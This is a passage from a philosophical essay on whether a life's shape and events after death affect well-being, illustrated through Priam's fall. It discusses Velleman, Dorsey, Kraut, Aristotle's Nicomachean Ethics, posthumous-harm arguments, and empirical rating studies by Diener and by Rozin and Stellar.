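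### Whether the good years become worse

Velleman holds that how well a person fares at a given time depends only on facts about that time. Later events can change what earlier years contribute to the life, but not how good those years were. He observes that nobody says a man who died in the middle of his work had been faring worse and worse simply because he kept acquiring ambitions he would not fulfil.

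Kauppinen and Dorsey both allow later events to change the momentary value of earlier ones. Dorsey argues that winning the Heisman Trophy, the main award in American college football, is worth more to a player who has trained for years than to a stranger who wanders into the ceremony and wins it. That seems true, but it shows only that earlier events can affect the value of later ones, not that Priam's late misfortune can change the value of his earlier years.

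The two approaches can still give Priam's life as a whole the same value. Velleman could leave the seven good decades at +8 each and value the life at 32 instead of 46. Dorsey could lower each of those decades to +6 because of what came later, and also get 32 by adding. Dorsey grants that the two methods would rank lives in the same way, so he thinks the importance of a life's shape does not refute adding. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to count the loss against the earlier decades or only against the whole life. Velleman's version seems preferable for Priam, because it lets us say that he fared well in the years when he plainly did and still admit that his life turned out badly.

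### Resistance to the narrative view

Richard Kraut, in a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, defends a simpler method, in which we add up the good in a life and subtract the bad, giving every period equal weight. On his view, narrative matters only when it affects a person's experience. Since Priam lived to see his city fall, Kraut can count his grief, including his grief that his life's work had come to nothing, but cannot count the failure separately. If Priam had died believing a false report that Troy was safe, Kraut would have to say that its ruin made his life no worse. As in the case of Hector dying abroad, whether that is acceptable depends on whether a life can go badly in ways the person never notices.

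*A new well-being atomism* (2022) defends the claim that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments. Unlike Kraut's proposal, it includes an account of momentary well-being meant to accommodate what people find important in narratives. This makes it harder to refute with examples like Velleman's marriage case, but brings it closer to what Dorsey already allows.

Berg, in *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, objects that many good lives make poor stories. Her character Becca is a tailor who likes her work, turns down chances to expand her business, tries one creative hobby after another and performs magic at her nephews' birthday parties. Her life has little plot, and nothing seems wrong with it. Berg also argues that if a good story requires people to pursue and achieve goals in the ordinary sense, too many good lives don't make good stories. But if having fun also counts as a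 goal, she argues, talk of stories adds nothing to simpler theories such as hedonism, the view that pleasure is what makes a life good.

Berg is right that a life does not need a plot. But she accepts that narrative matters for some people and some pursuits, and preserving a city for one's heirs is clearly a goal. Her suggestion that other theories can explain the value of success is a stronger objection to the narrative view. Priam wanted Troy to survive and it did not, so a theory that equates well-being with getting what one wants can explain the loss without appealing to narrative.

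Velleman replies by supposing that throughout the ten bad years of marriage the person also longed, just as strongly, to start again with someone else. Each ending then satisfies one desire and frustrates the other, but Velleman still prefers the ending in which the marriage succeeds, because the person had worked for it. Readers who do not share this preference have less reason to think that Priam's life needs a narrative explanation.

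### How people rate lives with different endings

Many of these arguments rely on reactions to imaginary lives, and psychologists have studied these reactions. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), Diener, Wirtz and Oishi reported three studies in which people judged how desirable various lives were. In one comparison, described in LitCharts' guide to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, participants read about Jen, a fictional woman who never married or had children. In some versions, she was extremely happy until she died instantly and painlessly in a car crash at thirty or sixty. Other versions gave her five more years, which were pleasant but less happy than the rest.

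Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one that continued with some mildly pleasant years. Diener and colleagues called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at twenty-four. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable when some moderately bad years followed the terrible ones. The researchers named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps. Adding moderate years to the middle of a life had a weaker effect than adding them to the end, which suggests that people were not simply averaging the years.

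These results show fairly clearly that people do not judge lives by adding up years of pleasure and pain, but they do not show whether people judge correctly. Participants' ratings did not depend on whether Jen died at thirty or at sixty, although thirty more years of great happiness are surely worth something. Anyone who trusts their judgments about endings needs a reason to distrust their judgments about length. Their preference for additional bad years is also hard to defend, since those years add suffering without removing any that came before.

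The comparison is also a weak test of the narrative view. Jen's last years were only less pleasant, and they ruined nothing she had worked for. Rozin and Stellar (2009) note in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, a follow-up on events after death, that most research on endings had varied how pleasant they were rather than what they meant. A closer test of Priam's case would describe two kings whose last decades were equally miserable, one because of illness and the other because he saw his city destroyed.

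## Whether events after death can harm the dead

Solon's rule works only if nothing more can go wrong for a man once he is dead. Yet in the usual story the Greeks enslave Priam's wife and daughters after killing him. If that was bad for Priam too, it was still too early to judge his life when he died. The same problem arises for Tellus, whom Solon ranked as the happiest of men. Solon did not say whether Tellus would still have ranked first if his grandchildren had died the year after he did.

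### Aristotle's puzzle about descendants

In chapter 10 Aristotle describes a man who has lived happily into old age and had a death worthy of his life. Some of his descendants, whether close or very distant, may be good people who get the life they deserve, while others fare badly. It would be odd if the dead man became happy at one time and wretched at another as their fortunes changed. But it would also be odd if their fortunes made no difference to him, at least for some time.

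In chapter 11 of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that denying that the fortunes of descendants and friends have any effect on the dead seems to him too unfriendly and too far from what people believe. He then observes that some of a man's own troubles matter to his life and others hardly do, and that the same holds for the troubles of his friends. Whether the man is alive or dead when they happen, he says, makes a much greater difference than whether the terrible deeds in a tragedy happen before the play begins or on the stage. In Euripides' *Hecuba*, for example, Priam has already died at the altar when the play opens, but the audience hears Polymestor scream as the women blind him.

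Aristotle also mentions a doubt whether the dead share in good or evil at all. He concludes that if anything does reach them, it must be "weak and almost negligible", or at least not enough to make unhappy people happy or to take blessedness away from those who have it. This agrees with his view that small pieces of luck do not change the happiness of the living. But the comparison with tragedy illustrates the difference between the living and the dead without explaining why it should be so large.

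### What happiness could mean for the dead

If happiness is an activity and the dead do nothing, it is hard to see how a dead man's descendants could add to his happiness or take away from it. In *La felicità aristotelica tra la morte e la sorte*, an Italian commentary on these pages, Verde (2013) answers that "happiness" cannot mean virtuous activity here and probably means the dead person's well-being or contentment.

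Greek poetry offered models of dead fathers receiving news of their sons. In the *Odyssey*, the ghost of Achilles asks about his son Neoptolemus and goes away rejoicing when he hears how well he fought at Troy. Pindar, in an ode for a runner's victory at Olympia, asks Echo to carry the news to the runner's dead father. Both fathers are conscious and learn what has happened from a messenger, whereas Aristotle compares the dead with a living man who is unaware of what has happened.

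Kurt Pritzl (1983) gives Greek beliefs about the dead the most weight. DuBois (2014), in *Does Happiness Die With Us?*, cites his point that Greek tradition made the dead "inactive but conscious", and aware above all of how their descendants were faring. Pritzl thinks Aristotle wanted to reconcile this opinion with his own theory. Keyinci (2017), in *Aristoteles'in Solon'u*, adds that Pritzl takes Aristotle to compare the dead to a living man who is unaware of something because both may find out later. Aristotle's lost dialogue *Eudemus* gives this reading some support, since, as Verde notes, Aristotle argued there for the immortality of the soul from customs such as pouring libations to the dead.

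But Greek opinion varied. DuBois contrasts Homer's joyless underworld with the mystery cults, which promised initiates prosperity there. In Book III, Aristotle reports the opinion that nothing is good or bad for the dead any longer.

Paul Gooch replied to Pritzl that Aristotle only wanted to show that beliefs about the afterlife are irrelevant to his account. Virtuous activity in this life determines who is happy, whether those beliefs are true or false. This reading best explains why Aristotle states his conclusion conditionally. If even conscious dead people would keep their happiness, he does not need to decide whether the dead are conscious.

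Later events might instead affect only our appraisal of a man, by raising or lowering his reputation. That would remove the difficulty about activity, but Dominic Scott, whom Keyinci cites, objects that Aristotle mentions honour and dishonour only once in this discussion, too little to support an interpretation. Scott also rejects Robert Solomon's suggestion that Aristotelian happiness consists largely in the fulfilment of desires that can come true after one's death, such as the desire that one's children live honourably. Scott replies that for Aristotle happiness depends on acting virtuously, not on getting what one wants. A Greek article, *Ο Αριστοτέλης για τη μεταθανάτια ευδαιμονία* (2011), proposes that events after death affect a man's blessedness but not his happiness. The wording of chapter 11 counts against this, since Aristotle says there that such events cannot take away blessedness.

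### The argument from unfelt harm

Aristotle's comparison with the unaware living man does not depend on Greek beliefs about ghosts. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, calls it the most important argument for *posthumous harm*, which is harm to a person from an event that happens after that person's death. The argument has two premises:

- An event can be bad for someone without affecting his experience.
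- If so, an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for him.

Heathwood assumes that people stop existing altogether when they die, since later events could harm the inhabitants of an afterlife in the ordinary way.

Nagel supports the first premise with the example of a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. This seems to be a misfortune even if he never suffers from it. Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, imagined an *experience machine* that could give a person floating in a tank the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people think this person would be worse off than someone who really did these things, even if neither could tell which life he was living. Anyone who holds that only experience matters must reject both judgments.

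The second premise is more doubtful, because the betrayed man, unlike the dead, exists. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, since death is absent while we exist and we no longer exist when it comes. The same reasoning applies to whatever happens afterwards. A victim need not exist when the *cause* of a harm occurs. A company that dumps toxic waste near a house may harm a child born there two years later. But the child exists when he falls ill, whereas Priam no longer exists when the Greeks enslave Hecuba.

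George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg separately argued in 1984 that events after death harm the person who was once alive. Feinberg had earlier proposed that such events really harm the person's interests, but he gave this up because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right". On the new account, it was bad for Priam, while he was alive, that his wish for his family's safety was going to fail.

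Scarre (2013), in *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, applies the account to a different version of the story, in which Priam dies content while the Greek fleet is still at sea and nobody in Troy suspects that it is coming. Scarre still finds it counter-intuitive to say that all was well with Priam, since his apparently lasting achievement was about to vanish.

Defenders of this account deny that it requires the Greeks to reach back in time and harm Priam before they landed. They use examples like one from Heathwood, in which Mia is smoking and says this cigarette will be her last. Five years later she smokes another. This makes it true that the earlier cigarette was not her last, but it causes nothing to happen five years earlier. Similarly, the sack of Troy makes it true that Priam's wish would fail. If having a wish that will fail is bad for a person, it was bad for Priam all along, even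 before anyone knew that his would fail.

James Stacey Taylor, who rejects posthumous harm, accepts the point about truth but asks to be shown that harm works the same way. Heathwood thinks it does, because the argument only combines a fact about the wish with the principle that a frustrated wish is bad for whoever has it. The dispute is therefore about that principle, not backward causation. Walter Glannon, whom Scarre quotes, would reject the principle because he takes harm to be a real change for the worse in a person's body or mind. On that view, Nagel's betrayed man isn't harmed either, so Glannon has to reject the first premise as well.

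### Wishes that no longer exist

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, raised a more serious difficulty, though he was not writing about the dead. Suppose his six-year-old son decides to ride a roller-coaster on his own fiftieth birthday. If the son no longer wants to at fifty, missing the ride does not seem bad for him. A dead man no longer wants anything, so by the same reasoning the burning of Troy could not harm Priam.

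Defenders of posthumous harm can say that the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty, whereas Priam's wish for his daughters to be free did not depend on his being alive to want it. Heathwood objects that even if the boy had wanted the ride whether or not he would still feel like it, missing it would not seem bad for him. A defender could instead disregard only those wishes that a person gave up by changing his mind, which Priam never did. But we would also disregard the boy's wish if he had lost it through a blow to the head.

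In both variants, though, a man of fifty has present wishes that may take precedence over a child's. Priam has no later self whose wishes could compete with the ones he died with. This is a reason to treat the two cases differently, but it does not prove that the failure of Priam's wish was bad for him.

Another reply is that missing the ride does harm the son, but that we may ignore the harm because it is in the past. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined a patient who would rather have had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday than face one hour tomorrow. Heathwood points out that posthumous harm might then be real but irrelevant to what anyone should do. That would matter to someone deciding whether to keep a promise to Priam, but less to someone asking how well Priam's life went, since past harms are part of the answer.

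### What theories of well-being imply for Priam

According to hedonism, nothing the Greeks did to Priam's family after his death could harm him. His fear for them as Neoptolemus approached would have harmed him, but just as much if they had later escaped.

Desire theories hold that it is bad for people when what they want fails to happen, so they imply that the enslavement did harm him. In their simplest form, they also imply that if Parfit meets a sick stranger, hopes he recovers and never hears of him again, the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's life better. Parfit found this implausible and recommended counting only desires about one's own life. Mark Overvold went further and excluded desires for events that can happen when the person does not exist, which rules out posthumous harm.

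Even Parfit's restriction may exclude too much. Scarre observes that parents may love their children for the children's own sake, not because they are theirs. Many people, he adds, think this is the purest kind of love. If Priam wanted Polyxena to live only for her sake, his wish was not about his own life, so on Parfit's view her death would not count against his life. Scarre finds that perverse and prefers to count any such desire that is strong and lasting enough.

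Objective-list theories hold that some things are good or bad for a person whatever his attitude to them. If the ruin of one's children is on the list, as Aristotle's examples suggest, the fall of Troy could harm even a king who did not care about it. Scarre imagines such a Priam, who lives for luxury and does not care what happens after he dies, and thinks his selfishness protects him from harm. A list theorist who disagrees will find it hard to say when the harm occurred, because this Priam never had a wish that failed. The theorist could say that it occurred at no particular time, but Heathwood considers this exception for the dead rather arbitrary, since ridicule behind a living man's back seems to harm him when it happens.

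### Whether the effect is slight

If later events affect the dead only slightly, the dead do not alternate between being happy and wretched. Pitcher and Feinberg's account rules out this alternation even if the effect is large, because it holds that later events only reveal how a man's wishes were always going to turn out. But it also implies that nobody could safely call a man happy even at his funeral, and it gives no reason to think the harm is slight. If Priam wanted above all that Troy should survive, its ruin greatly frustrated his wishes whether he died just before it or just after.

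The same event could still reasonably count for less after death. A living man whose family falls into slavery also grieves, and he loses the chance to act with them and for them. How much harm remains without these effects depends on why external goods matter, and neither Brown's account nor Irwin's explains why it should be slight. If Brown is right that losing these goods matters only because it hinders virtuous activity, the dead should not be affected at all. If Irwin is right that happiness includes such goods for their own sake, some harm remains, but it could be large.

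Distance in time may explain part of Aristotle's claim. Scarre suggests that the destruction of Troy a century later would have been less bad for Priam, since he is unlikely to have cared as much about it. But a poet who wanted immortal fame might care more about being remembered after two thousand years than after two hundred. *Speaking of the Dead* argues that our duty to respect a dead person's good name does not weaken with time, though this concerns whether we wrong the dead, not how much we harm them. In any case, Priam's family suffered almost immediately after his death.

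Aristotle appeals to what people believe, so how people rate such lives is relevant. Rozin and Stellar had 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania read eighteen short life stories and rate each from 0 to 100 for how good the life was and how much happiness and unhappiness it contained. Two stories appeared both with and without events after death. Alex discovers a drug at thirty-five, and the world praises him until he dies at seventy-five. In the longer version, people then find that the drug causes serious birth defects and has reportedly done more harm than good. Jose, a political activist, goes to prison as a traitor at thirty-five and lives there in terrible conditions until he dies at seventy-five. In the longer version, his country later recognises him as a hero and martyr.

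| Average rating | Story ends at death | Story continues after death |
|---|---|---|
| Alex: goodness of life | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| Alex: happiness | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Alex: unhappiness | 18.4 | 31.6 |
| Jose: goodness of life | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| Jose: happiness | 30.0 | 38.8 |
| Jose: unhappiness | 71.1 | 64.8 |

All six differences were statistically significant. An uneventful life with a wife, two children and a fly-fishing hobby scored 68.1 for goodness, so the discovery about the drug moved Alex's rating from well above that of an ordinary life to below it. The students' religiosity made almost no difference, although Rozin and Stellar did not ask whether they believed in an afterlife. In a second study, 38 undergraduates rated how engaging each story would be as a film or book. These ratings barely correlated with the goodness ratings (0.06), which suggests that the students did not simply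 rate a life as better because it made a better story.

These effects are considerable. But Alex's drug may already have been harming babies while he was alive, so the later event was partly a discovery about his work rather than a new misfortune. Jose's case doesn't have this complication, and the students disagree with Scarre about it. Scarre describes a painter modelled on Van Gogh and finds it strained to say that posthumous fame improved the life of a man who died in despair.

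The happiness ratings are a further reason for caution. Nothing that happened after Jose's death could have made him happier in prison, yet the students rated him almost nine points happier. Rozin and Stellar suggest that readers may have found it hard to ignore an outcome that Jose could not know. The same mistake may have inflated the shift in the goodness ratings, though that shift was about twice as large. Neither story covers what happened to the man's children after he died, which is the case Aristotle was asking about.
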